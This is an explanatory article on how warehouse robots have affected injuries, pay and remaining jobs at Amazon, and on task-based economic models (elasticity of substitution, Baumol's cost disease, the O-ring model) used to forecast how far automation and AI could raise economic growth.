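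According to official figures, US warehouses in 2025 had 1.4 injury cases per 100 full-time workers that led to days away from work, and 2.5 that led only to a job transfer or restriction. If a conventional warehouse had these rates, applying the study's percentages would reduce severe cases from 1.4 to 0.8 but increase the others from 2.5 to 4.4. The total would rise from 3.9 to about 5.3, so a robotic warehouse could have more injuries overall but fewer severe ones.

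The researchers attribute at least part of the increase in non-severe injuries to faster work. They also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) reports that staff at robotic sites found the work less physically exhausting, but some had to pick two to three times as many items an hour. Some described burnout, and others said they "zoned out". People who post online may not be typical, but the increase in pick rates is similar to the gains Kiva's engineers reported. Workers walk less but reach and grasp many more times per shift, using the same joints.

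Other evidence on injuries is harder to interpret. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions with an interest in the dispute, found higher injury rates at Amazon's robotic sites in data from 2017 to 2020. Respondents to its online survey of nearly 1,000 workers also blamed robots for a faster pace. According to Fortune (2019), an investigation by the news organisation Reveal found that the serious injury rate at an older warehouse in Tracy nearly quadrupled in the four years after robots arrived. That conflicts with the study's 40 percent reduction, but it is only one site.

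Amazon calls the critical reports flawed and out of date. According to InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026), the company says its worldwide rate of recorded incidents has fallen by 43 percent since 2019, and its rate of injuries that cause missed work by 70 percent. These figures don't compare robotic sites with conventional ones.

The study period also ended before Amazon introduced most of its handling arms, so the results describe what happens when machines take over transport and people still grasp the items. Robots that handle items on the highest and lowest shelves could reduce strains rather than increase them, provided managers don't raise the pace for everyone else in response.

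The evidence on pay is less direct. According to Wagedex, the median stocker or order filler earned 36.3 percent more in May 2025 than in May 2019, while pay in the median occupation rose by 24.5 percent. In the warehousing industry, the occupation's median was $21.49 an hour, about 20 percent above the national median of $17.95. In September 2026 Amazon raised its minimum starting pay for full-time US operations staff to $20 an hour. *Amazon raises minimum starting pay for full-time core operations employees to $20/hour* (Madan, 2026) puts the average at nearly $24. Robots may have raised pay by making each worker more productive, but competition for staff would raise it too, and these figures don't compare similar workers with and without robots.

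### Which jobs remain, and what do they cost?

With transport and sorting automated, people at Amazon mostly handle items, deal with exceptions and maintain equipment. Amazon officials told WHYY that automation shifts employees towards quality management and robot maintenance. But a manager at a heavily automated Amazon site told The New York Times that only about 100 of its 2,500 employees, or 4 percent, oversaw the robots. Amazon says its newer sites have about 30 percent more skilled jobs, such as engineering and maintenance. If the 100 jobs reflect that increase, a comparable older site would have about 77, and automation would have added only about 23.

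National statistics can't confirm this pattern because they classify workers by occupation rather than by task. An order filler who walks ten miles a day is in the same category as one who stands at a station and grasps an item every few seconds.

Economists often predict that spending shifts towards whatever task machines can't do. Suppose a warehouse spends 40 cents to pick an item, 30 cents on walking and 10 cents on handling. If robots replace the walking for 6 cents, the pick costs 16 cents and the share spent on handling rises from 25 to 63 percent. The warehouse still spends 10 cents on handling each item, so its total spending on handling rises only if it handles more items or pays more for each one.

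Warehouses have probably experienced both. Hours worked have more than tripled since 2000, and order fillers' pay has grown faster than most. But online shopping could have produced much of this without automation, since it moves work from customers to employees. A supermarket customer walks the aisles and picks the groceries for free, while an online grocer has to pay someone or buy a machine to do it.

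Figures for stockers and order fillers across the economy give only limited support to the prediction. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 2,842,060 of them in May 2022, slightly more than in May 2025. Their mean annual pay rose from $35,550 to $39,540 over those three years, so their total pay rose from about $101 billion to $112 billion. All of that growth came from higher wages, and inflation probably accounts for most of it.

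## How much can one unautomated task hold back an economy?

Even if machines did almost everything in an economy at no cost, the few tasks left to people could limit its output. The limit depends on how much of total spending goes to those tasks, how easily the economy can make up for a shortage of them by doing more of something else, and whether people who lose their old work can take up the tasks that remain.

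Economists study this with a task-based model, which divides production into many tasks. For each task, companies use labour or capital, whichever is cheaper. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a model in which total output *Y* depends on the output of each task (*Y*₁, *Y*₂ and so on) and a weight for its importance (*a*₁, *a*₂ and so on). In simplified form:

*Y*^(−*e*) = *a*₁ × *Y*₁^(−*e*) + *a*₂ × *Y*₂^(−*e*) + …, where *e* = (1 − σ)/σ

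The symbol σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another.

### Why a shortage of one task matters

Suppose output depends on two equally weighted tasks, carrying and grasping. At first each produces 100 units, and so does the whole operation. Robots then increase carrying, while grasping stays at 100.

| σ | Output if carrying rises to 1,000 | Output if carrying is unlimited |
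|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 134 | 135 |
| 0.5 | 182 | 200 |
| 2 | 433 | No limit |

When σ is below one, output stays finite even if carrying is unlimited. Grasping is then a weak link, or bottleneck, meaning a task whose scarcity limits total output. Every task is also essential. If grasping stopped, its term in the formula would become infinite and output would fall to zero, however much carrying the robots did.

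A single warehouse is close to the top row, because every item must be grasped at least once and extra trips can't replace a grasp. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) assumes this extreme case for work done as a sequence of steps. A whole economy should have a higher σ, because people can choose options that need less handling when handling is expensive. For example, they can stream a film instead of ordering a disc, or buy one large pack instead of ten small ones.

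The model also has a rule for when a company automates a task. Capital does the task if its cost per unit is no higher than labour's:

*r*/*k* ≤ *w*/*l*

Here *r* is the hourly cost of a machine, *w* is the hourly wage, and *k* and *l* are the units a machine and a person produce in an hour. In the truck-unloading example, the person is cheaper if the work runs for one shift, and the robot is cheaper if it runs for two.

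If a company switches a task from people to machines when the two cost the same, the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines' productivity at the tasks they do has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs.

### What would infinitely productive machines add?

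Jones and Tonetti derive a simple formula for an extreme case, in which machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes. The formula uses each task's cost share, the fraction of total cost spent on that task.

1. Divide both sides of the output formula by *Y*^(−*e*). The terms on the right now add up to 1. In competitive markets, each term equals the cost share of its task.
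2. Let *s* be the combined cost share of the tasks that machines will take over. The remaining tasks have a cost share of 1 − *s*.
3. Let the output of the automated tasks grow without limit. Because the exponent is negative, their terms shrink to zero.
4. Only the remaining tasks are left on the right, so (new output ÷ old output)^(−*e*) = 1 − *s*.
5. Solving for the ratio gives:

new output ÷ old output = (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

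Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP. Infinitely productive software would therefore raise GDP by only 2 percent if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1 percent if σ is 0.3.

A broader example covers all cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely on a computer. About two-thirds of GDP goes to labour, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of that share pays for cognitive tasks, so *s* is one-third. With σ at 0.3, machines that did all cognitive work for free would multiply output by 1.5^(0.3/0.7), or about 1.19, a gain of only 19 percent.

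The next table shows how much larger output would be in other cases.

| Tasks with infinite productivity | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of costs | 1.005 times | 1.009 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One-third of costs | 1.11 times | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Half of costs | 1.19 times | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 95% of costs | 2.1 times | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

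In the bottom row, people still do tasks that account for 5 percent of costs, which is more than the 2.4 percent of US wages that go to the three main handling occupations. Even this small share caps output, but the cap can be very high. It also depends so heavily on σ that a cap means very little unless σ is given with it.

These are one-off increases in the level of output, so their effect on growth depends on how long they take. A 3.6-fold rise over 20 years is about 6.6 percent a year, while a 20-fold rise is about 16 percent. US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870.

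### What if displaced workers move to the remaining tasks?

The formula assumes that nothing changes in the remaining tasks, so people who used to do cognitive work stop producing once it is automated. In a warehouse where every item needs a trip and a grasp, for example, automating the trips adds nothing to output unless the people who used to walk start grasping more. At Kiva's customers they did, because the same workers had been doing both tasks.

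We can add the same adjustment to the cognitive-work example. Suppose cognitive workers make up half the workforce, and all of them move to the remaining labour tasks, where they are as productive as existing workers. With σ still at 0.3, *e* is 7/3.

1. At the start, cognitive labour, other labour and capital each receive one-third of costs.
2. Automation reduces the cognitive term from 0.333 to zero.
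3. Twice as many people now do the other labour tasks, so the output of those tasks doubles. Their term shrinks by a factor of 2^(−7/3), or 0.198, from 0.333 to 0.066.
4. The capital term stays at 0.333, so the total is 0.399.
5. Output rises by a factor of 0.399^(−3/7), or about 1.48.

Moving the workers therefore increases the gain from 19 to 48 percent. The next table varies the assumptions.

| What happens in the remaining tasks | Gain in output |
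|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 19% |
| Displaced workers join, half as productive as the others | 39% |
| Displaced workers join, equally productive | 48% |
| Displaced workers join, equally productive, and capital doubles too | 138% |

With capital fixed, even an unlimited supply of workers would raise output by only about 60 percent, because machines and buildings would become the bottleneck. Pay is even more sensitive to the amount of capital. If displaced workers move into the unautomated task and capital stays fixed, average pay falls by about 63 percent, even though output rises by half. If capital also doubles, average pay rises by about 78 percent. How fast companies can build trucks, warehouses and machines therefore matters a great deal for workers as well as for growth.

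In the 5 percent case, the remaining tasks employ 7.5 percent of the workforce at first, if all workers earn the same and those tasks use only labour. Moving everyone else into them would multiply the number of people doing them by 13.3 and, with σ at 0.3, raise the cap from 3.6 to about 48 times today's output.

Such a complete move is unlikely. An accountant could probably learn to stow items fairly quickly, since warehouses constantly take on new staff, but other tasks take much longer to learn. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may resist automation include rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom. Some displaced workers would also retire or refuse the work.

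Unlike the simple formula, *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI, assumes that workers can move freely to whatever tasks machines can't yet do. It acknowledges that slower movement would make bottlenecks worse. Jones and Tonetti's full growth model also concentrates labour on the shrinking set of unautomated tasks, so only their simpler calculations assume that workers don't change tasks. The 19 percent figure is best read as the gain before anyone has had time to change jobs.

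### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol observed that a string quartet takes as many musicians to play as it did when Beethoven wrote it. Factories had become far more productive, and musicians would have left for other work if their pay hadn't kept up with factory pay. Concerts therefore became more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Baumol's cost disease is this tendency for spending to shift towards the work whose productivity grows most slowly.

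The task-based model produces the same effect when σ is below one. In the next table, people again start out doing tasks that account for 5 percent of costs, but the productivity of the machines' tasks rises by a finite amount while the amount of human work stays the same.

| Machine productivity | Output, σ = 0.3 | Share spent on human tasks, σ = 0.3 | Output, σ = 0.5 | Share spent on human tasks, σ = 0.5 |
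|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 1.8 times | 21% | 1.9 times | 10% |
| 10 times | 3.5 times | 92% | 6.9 times | 34% |
| 100 times | 3.6 times | Almost 100% | 16.8 times | 84% |
| Unlimited | 3.6 times | 100% | 20 times | 100% |

With σ at 0.3, making machines ten times as productive brings output almost to its cap, so the unrealistic assumption of infinite productivity makes little difference. Further improvements to the machines then add little, and growth slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, unless more people move into those tasks or machines take them over.

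A task can therefore account for a tiny share of costs today and still become the largest expense in the economy. But its high price would also be a strong reason to automate it. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models these opposing effects and finds that when tasks are complements, the spread of automation to new tasks can outweigh the Baumol effect, so capital's share of income grows. US history is more consistent with the two effects counteracting each other than with either one dominating. In Jones and Tonetti's data, capital's share of private business income was 35 percent in 1950, 33 percent in 2000 and 42 percent in 2023.

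### The O-ring model and the tasks left in a job

The O-ring model applies similar reasoning to a single product or job. The economist Michael Kremer introduced it in 1993 and named it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The model multiplies the quality of all the steps together, so one bad step can ruin the rest. The success rates of the seven stages of a robot's grasp multiply in the same way.

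Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, use the idea to study what happens when machines take over part of a job. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explains the arithmetic. A worker divides *h* hours equally among *n* tasks. The quality of each task is the time spent on it multiplied by the worker's skill, *a*, which gives:

output before = (*ah*/*n*)^*n*

Machines then do *k* of the tasks at quality θ, and the worker divides the same hours among the rest:

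output after = θ^*k* × (*ah*/(*n* − *k*))^(*n* − *k*)

Suppose a job has four tasks and a machine takes over one, doing it exactly as well as the worker did. The worker can spend a third more time on each of the other three, so output rises by a factor of (4/3)³, or about 2.4. Output would rise as long as the machine did its task more than about 42 percent as well as the worker.

The assumption that a third more time makes work a third better is generous. A packer with extra time may close a box more neatly, but the customer will barely notice. In warehouses most of the gain has been in quantity, because pickers who no longer walk pick more items. Some experimental evidence does support the general idea that workers put more effort into what is left when a machine takes over one of their tasks. *Automation Enables Specialization* reports a field experiment with supermarket cashiers, who normally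 scan purchases and collect payment. Those who scanned faster took longer to collect payment, which suggests that effort on one task made the other harder.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that partial automation can raise labour income, because better machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. They argue that indices of how "exposed" each job is to AI will therefore overstate job losses if they just add up the tasks a machine can do. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes a 2015 passage in which the economist David Autor made a similar point about the value of the remaining human steps.

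The protection ends when machines can do the last task. Imas argues that warehouse jobs are at particular risk because they contain few tasks. A company that spends $10 million to automate one of a consultant's 20 tasks still has to employ the consultant, but spending the same amount to automate the only task a picker still does can save the picker's whole wage. Removing walking from the job may have made a picker's time more valuable and a robot hand a better investment.

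Demand affects the outcome too. If pickers become twice as productive, a warehouse needs fewer of them unless lower prices or faster delivery lead customers to order at least twice as much.

Companies may also automate several steps together. Demirer and colleagues show that if machines already do the steps on either side, it can be worth automating a step that people do better, because this avoids handing the work back and forth. They find that AI is indeed more likely to perform a step when it performs the neighbouring ones. The same reasoning could apply to a robot that unloads a trailer straight onto a robot-built pallet.

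### How low is σ?

No one has measured σ directly for the tasks in a whole economy. Economists infer it from the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how much companies shift from workers to machines when wages rise relative to the cost of machines. Part of that shift comes from automating tasks that workers used to do, which σ excludes. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat estimates of the capital-labour elasticity as an upper bound on σ.

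Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, which would make bottlenecks fairly weak. But journals tend to favor some results, and many studies used methods that push the estimate up. After correcting for both, Gechert and colleagues put the average at 0.3. Oberfield and Raval, in *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (2020), used data on individual factories to estimate a value of 0.5 to 0.7 for US manufacturing.

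A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s, and computers now do many more tasks. Yet the share of US private business income that goes to computers fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent in recent years, according to Jones and Tonetti. If σ were above one, that share should have grown as computers became cheaper and better. The decline suggests that people would rather spend the savings on other things than buy enough extra computing to offset its falling price. However, the share rose from 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the late 1990s, so the pattern can reverse for a few years when companies find new uses for computers.

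Jerbashian, by contrast, finds in *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital* that computers, communications equipment and intellectual property together act as substitutes for labour in nine European countries, with an elasticity above one, while traditional capital is a complement. AI software resembles the capital that replaces labour more easily. This suggests that estimates based on old factory machinery could understate how quickly AI will replace workers. It doesn't prove that σ is above one, because companies also raise this elasticity when they automate new tasks with software.

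Most of this evidence is consistent with a σ between about 0.2 and 0.6, but the predicted gain from automation varies widely within that range. In slides from January 2026, Jones and Tonetti used 0.5, which implies a 50 percent gain from automating all cognitive work. By March they had lowered σ to 0.3, and the gain fell to 19 percent. A later version uses 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). That value would reduce the gain to 11 percent.

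The choice of cost share can hide such changes. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports that replacing all cognitive labour also raises GDP by 19 percent in an essay Jones published that summer. But in that essay cognitive labour makes up half of all inputs instead of a third, and with that share GDP rises by 19 percent only if σ is about 0.2.

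### Can redesign make bottlenecks looser?

Estimates of σ describe how companies and customers responded in the past. Given more time, they can redesign products and workplaces so that scarce tasks matter less. In the bookshop example, Kiva's moving shelves cut the number of times workers grasped each book from three to one, so the warehouse could ship up to three times as many books with the same number of grasps. It used more transport and less grasping, which is the kind of substitution σ measures.

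But once each book needs only one grasp, more transport can't reduce the number of grasps further. Redesign may therefore make σ look high for a decade while a company removes unnecessary handling, then low again once only necessary handling is left.

Historical evidence that σ rises over time is weak. Oberfield and Raval find that the elasticity has fallen slightly since 1970, even though their estimate captures some long-term adjustment by allowing production to move between factories as well as change within them. Jerbashian reports an elasticity above one that rose between 1996 and 2008 but has since fallen.

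Averages over long periods could still miss a sudden reorganisation. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that gradual technical progress changes the content of jobs a little at a time, while standardised interfaces can reorganise jobs all at once. The shipping container reorganised ports in a similar way within a few years, so a σ estimated from dock work in the 1950s would have been a poor guide to what followed.

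Companies can also make people more productive at the bottleneck. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) criticises Jones and Tonetti for assuming that new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, when companies have a strong incentive to aim research at the scarcest ones. Coey also questions the assumption that each task uses either capital or labour, since people and machines often do a task together.

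Amazon's stowing robots support this second criticism because they suggest that a robot can ease a bottleneck long before it can work alone. The person who feeds them is up to 2.8 times as productive as someone stowing by hand, before subtracting time spent on exceptions. If stowing were the only bottleneck and every other task were free, making stowing 2.8 times as productive would multiply total output by 2.8, whatever the value of σ.

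The argument about incentives is less convincing for warehouses. Picking has long been the most expensive step, yet people still do most of it. Strong incentives attract research but don't guarantee quick results. Coey might reply that AI has only recently made that research productive.

Bayesian Investor thinks the debate about σ will soon matter much less. If general-purpose robots arrive around 2030, companies could build more of them whenever they need more physical work done, so energy or something else would replace human labour as the bottleneck. That is right about labour, but σ would still determine how much an energy shortage held back the rest of the economy.

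### Do the most expensive tasks go first?

Estimates of how much automation has contributed to growth in Jones and Tonetti's work depend on the order in which companies automate tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume that newly automated tasks use at least as much labour, on average, as the tasks people still do. They defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, arguing that the tasks people are bad at should take them many hours and should be easy for machines. They say other researchers could test the assumption.

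Walking in warehouses passes the test. Robots took it over first, and it had taken about three-quarters of a typical picker's time, much more than the average of one-half if walking and grasping are the only two tasks.

But Moravec's paradox doesn't explain this result. Walking is at least as ancient a skill as grasping, so under the paradox we would expect both to be automated late. Walking used a lot of labour because warehouses are large, and it was easy to automate because engineers could replace legs with wheels on a flat, marked floor. Jones and Tonetti recognise that if some tasks matter more than others, the link between labour cost and the order of automation weakens.

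The result also depends on how finely the work is divided. If picking counts as a single task, the assumption fails, because picking was the largest warehouse expense and companies automated much of storage and sorting before it. Recent developments also fit the assumption poorly. Amazon's robot arms have made the most progress with closed parcels, while people still do most of the stowing and picking of loose items, work that probably uses more labour. Since Kiva, companies seem to have automated the tasks with the least variation first, regardless of what those tasks cost.

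An error in this assumption would matter a lot. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in private business since 1950, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If newly automated tasks used only half as much labour as the average remaining task, that minimum would drop to about 0.1 points. Halving the rate of automation, which they tried as a separate check, has the same effect in their equations. That check was warranted because they measured the rate by asking ChatGPT which tasks in each industry were automated in each decade.

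One industry can't overturn an assumption about an economy-wide average, and the walking example shows that the assumption sometimes holds. But if automation generally starts with the easiest tasks and leaves expensive ones, the tasks people still do will make up a larger share of costs at any given stage, and the cap on output will be lower. With σ at 0.3 and no movement of workers, output could rise 3.6-fold if those tasks account for 5 percent of costs, but only 1.8-fold if they account for 25 percent.

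## What do forecasts of AI-driven growth assume about physical work?

Forecasts of economic growth around 2040 range from just over 2 percent a year to at least 30 percent. Much of the difference comes from when forecasters expect robots to take over physical work and how much they think the rest of the economy can grow before then.

### Jones and Tonetti's two futures

Jones and Tonetti extended their task-based model to simulate the coming decades. The simulation is a loop:

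1. Research produces ideas, which make machines better at every task, though machines suit some tasks much more than others.
2. When a machine becomes cheaper than a person at a task, companies automate it.
3. Automation raises total output.
4. A fixed share of output pays for more research. New ideas get harder to find as old ones accumulate, which slows the loop.

The model was run with two assumptions about how fast machines improve. In the first, machines improve at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improve at theirs, which is the estimate for US private business since 1950. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 points.

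| | Past patterns continue | Every industry is like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Growth per year | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above its old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060 |
| If people always do 3% of tasks | No visible difference for 75 years | Income stays finite |

Infinite income means the equations no longer describe a real economy, since energy or land would run short first. The dates in the fast case are also a little early, because that simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2 percent, about twice the long-run rate. If growth instead broke from its past rate in 2027, the economy would reach the same point roughly seven years later.

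The model has no separate category for physical work. Tasks differ only in how well they suit machines, so stowing a bag of rice and running a kindergarten classroom could both be among the last to be automated. If some physical tasks always need people, the slow scenario doesn't change for 75 years, because machines take that long to work through the easier tasks. In the fast scenario, those physical tasks matter sooner because everything else improves faster, and they determine whether income explodes before 2060.

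The fast future also requires robots to keep up with computers. A lead that grows by 9.5 points a year doubles about every seven years. Handling robots have improved faster than that on speed alone. The best robot in the 2015 Picking Challenge handled about 30 items an hour, and Amazon's stowing robots averaged 224 in March 2025, or 22 percent growth a year. But this compares a laboratory prototype picking items with a commercial machine stowing them. The model also measures output per unit of capital, and a faster robot may cost more.

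### How much depends on a chatbot's estimates?

The simulations use an automation rate, the share of the remaining human tasks that companies automate each year. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list at least 100 tasks essential to an industry since 1950, then estimate what percentage of each task machines did at ten-year intervals. With every task weighted equally, the average for private business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. People's share therefore fell from 67 to 19 percent, a decline of about 1.7 percent a year.

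The average depends on how finely the list divides the work. Amazon's Kent warehouse has automated none of its picking if the list counts picking as one task, but at least a quarter if it counts walking, searching, grasping and checking separately.

Jones and Tonetti tried half the automation rate in their account of the past, but didn't rerun the simulations with it. Their formula for the strength of the feedback loop, Φ (phi), gives a rough idea of the effect:

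Φ ≈ (*p* + *x*/(1 − σ)) ÷ *g*

Here *p* is the yearly improvement in people's productivity, *x* is the automation rate and *g* is the initial growth rate of total output, 3 percent a year. Jones and Tonetti set *p* at 0.5 percent by introspection. Growth eventually settles at a steady rate if Φ is below one and explodes if Φ is above one. The next table applies their formulas to the original rates and to half of each, with σ at 0.3.

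| Future | Automation rate | Φ | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past patterns | 1.7% | About 1 | Growth climbs very slowly towards 19% a year |
| Past patterns, half the rate | 0.85% | 0.6 | Growth settles at about 1.3% a year |
| Computers | 4% | 2.1 | Explosion after about 23 years |
| Computers, half the rate | 2% | 1.1 | Explosion after about 200 years |

The explosion dates come from a simplified equation, which reaches the explosion in 23 years, while the full simulation takes about 40. A lower automation rate would also change other parts of the calibration. Even so, halving one set of chatbot estimates changes the forecast from slowly accelerating growth to growth a little below today's rate, and moves the explosion too far into the future to forecast usefully.

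Jones and Tonetti describe the paper as preliminary, and its numbers have changed between versions. Machines' lead over people was at least 5 points a year in the February 2026 abstract and at least 3 in the March one. Bayesian Investor discusses a later version in which growth in the fast future reaches 13 percent by 2040, instead of almost 10.

### Robots that build robots

Other forecasters start from the fact that companies can build more machines but not more people. If AI could do people's work, investment could expand the workforce too, and a larger workforce would also produce more ideas. In a 2023 review of the arguments, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu concluded that explosive growth, about ten times today's rate, was plausible if AI could replace people in most kinds of work, but that high confidence wasn't justified. Physical bottlenecks were among the questions they left open.

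Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model uses a similar mechanism and lets users explore scenarios by entering their own assumptions. It links the share of tasks that AI can do to the computing power behind the AI. That link doesn't easily account for robot hands that wear out in less than a year, so a user who expects them to hold back progress would have to assume slower automation overall.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate of what happens once robots can do the physical work. Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. In the model, robots and computer chips replace workers, and the economy has to produce them along with everything else. Binder then calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could copy itself.

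Binder estimates that physical output could double roughly every year, or every 20 months if half of output went to consumption. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive would barely affect the result, because they are a small part of what the economy would have to build. Growth would start more slowly, since few autonomous factories exist today, and electricity generation would take about four years to double. Binder measures physical quantities such as steel and machinery and doesn't convert them into GDP.

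#### Would human-level AI bring capable robots?

Binder assumes that AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. As evidence that the hardware is good enough, he points out that people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and that amputees farm and weld with simple hooks that have no sense of touch.

Today's robots are much less capable than that. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), robots succeed in 12 percent of real household tasks, compared with 89.4 percent on a simulated benchmark. Figure's robots did better in September, at 56 percent on three chores. But neither result refutes Binder, because human-level AI wasn't controlling those robots. A better test would be to have skilled people operate warehouse arms remotely and count the items they stow in an hour. If they matched someone working by hand, the robots'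 limitation would be control, but if they were far slower, better AI alone wouldn't be enough.

The picking problem may also matter less to Binder's argument than it does to a retailer. A factory that builds robots can order the same parts in the same trays every day, while an online shop has to handle whatever its customers buy. Robots could therefore multiply in factories while people still picked retail orders by hand. Repair is a more serious obstacle, because an economy full of machines would need a great deal of it. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), an index of how well robots can perform job tasks, finds that they can do little of the work in general repair jobs even in highly controlled settings.

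#### One task in 20

Binder replies to the bottleneck argument that workers can switch tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers, because everyone else could move to that task. He expects someone to have automated it by then.

The limit on growth depends on how much human time the remaining tasks take. According to Anthropic, robots can perform three-quarters of US physical tasks, mostly in limited settings, and those tasks take up 34 percent of working hours. If the other quarter takes a proportionate share of time, that is about 11 percent of hours. Production could then still grow about ninefold, rather than 20-fold.

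People would have to change jobs very quickly, though. If production doubled every year, the share of the workforce doing the remaining tasks would also have to double every year, from 5 percent to 10, 20, 40 and then 80. In a US workforce of about 155 million, the last doubling would require 62 million people to change jobs in one year. A shortage of workers would probably slow growth well before production reached 20 times its starting level.

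### AI that directs human hands

*The industrial explosion*, from the research group Forethought, proposes a way to speed up physical work before robots are ready. In the first of its three stages, AI directs human workers. In the second, robots run the factories and build more robots. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, describes the third stage as manufacturing with atomic precision and discusses the case for an economy that doubles every week.

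In *Teleoperated Humans*, Kaufman (2026) also thinks computers that tell people what to do are more realistic in the next few years than robots. He gives the example of satellite navigation, where the software plans the route while the driver steers and watches for pedestrians. Much of what is hard for a robot is easy for a person, and a person who follows instructions avoids many of the legal and social limits on what AI can do.

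Warehouses such as Amazon's in Kent already direct pickers and packers in this way. Forethought argues that AI direction could multiply physical output tenfold within a few years, but that would be hard to achieve in picking with instructions alone. A picker at a good station already handles about 400 items an hour, or one every nine seconds, and a tenfold increase would mean handling more than one item a second.

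Some of the increase could come from people who leave office work. If physical tasks make up about 45 percent of working hours, as the figures in Anthropic's robot index imply, moving everyone into them would multiply the hours spent on physical work by 2.2. Output per hour would then have to rise about 4.5-fold. Better machines, fewer mistakes and better-organised factories could provide part of that. Directing workers better would probably raise output more in construction, where they often wait for materials or for another trade to finish, than at a picking station where software has already removed most of the waiting.

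### Low estimates, then and now

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that over the next decade AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, the part of output that growth in labour and capital can't explain. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI would affect by the average cost saving. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs and estimated 0.7 points a year.

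Both calculations date from an earlier period of AI. Binder objects that Acemoglu's calculation essentially held AI at its 2023 abilities for ten years, and AI has since advanced far beyond them. Physical work played little part in Acemoglu's estimate because the tasks it counted as exposed to AI were mostly ones a language model could help with.

More recent cautious forecasts have a different basis. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) considers what would happen if AI and advanced robots could perform every task a person can. He thinks growth would still probably speed up only gradually, because the large gains come after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Better AI therefore counts against Acemoglu's forecast much more than against Jones's.

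### Are forecasts of AI research also forecasts of GDP?

The shortest timelines concern AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published by the AI Futures Project in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance of AI able to automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028.

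Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on a report by the evaluation group METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for around 80 percent of the acceleration. From these two estimates, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast.

A company could reach either milestone without a robot that can pick up a tennis ball, and neither is a prediction about GDP. The dates also depend on how quickly AI improves at work that is hard to check. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures Project's model so that AI takes longer to learn to judge whether a measured improvement has real value. This moves the model's date for AI that outperforms top experts from June 2027 to February 2029. Some physical work, such as loading trailers, is hard to check for similar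 reasons.

The cost-share model gives a rough estimate of how much automating office work would add to growth. With σ at 0.3, the gain from automating all cognitive work ranged from 19 percent, if nobody changes jobs, to 138 percent, if displaced workers change jobs and capital doubles. Spread over ten years, that would add about 1.8 to 9 percentage points a year to growth. The boost would then end unless robots could take over the physical work. If AI can do white-collar work in 2027, growth in the early 2030s could therefore be as low as 4 percent or above 10 percent, depending mostly on how quickly people change jobs and companies add capital.

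Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* covers a similar range for the US in 2030, using a model that treats jobs as bundles of tasks. In scenarios where AI raises growth to as much as twice its normal rate, unemployment stays within its historical range. In scenarios where growth is faster than any on record, society becomes far richer, but wages and job prospects worsen for knowledge workers. This is the pattern to expect if machines take over office work first and manual workers remain scarce.

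### What do critics say about weak links?

Coey argues that a model fitted to more than 40 years of data can't take account of what AI has done in the past few. One of his examples is research. Jones and Tonetti use a parameter of −2 for how strongly past ideas affect the search for new ones, which means progress gets harder. If AI raised it to −1 by helping scientists search and combine earlier work, Φ in the slow future would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth would eventually explode. But by the same simplified equation, the explosion would take more than a century, so this change alone wouldn't produce the growth that AI optimists expect.

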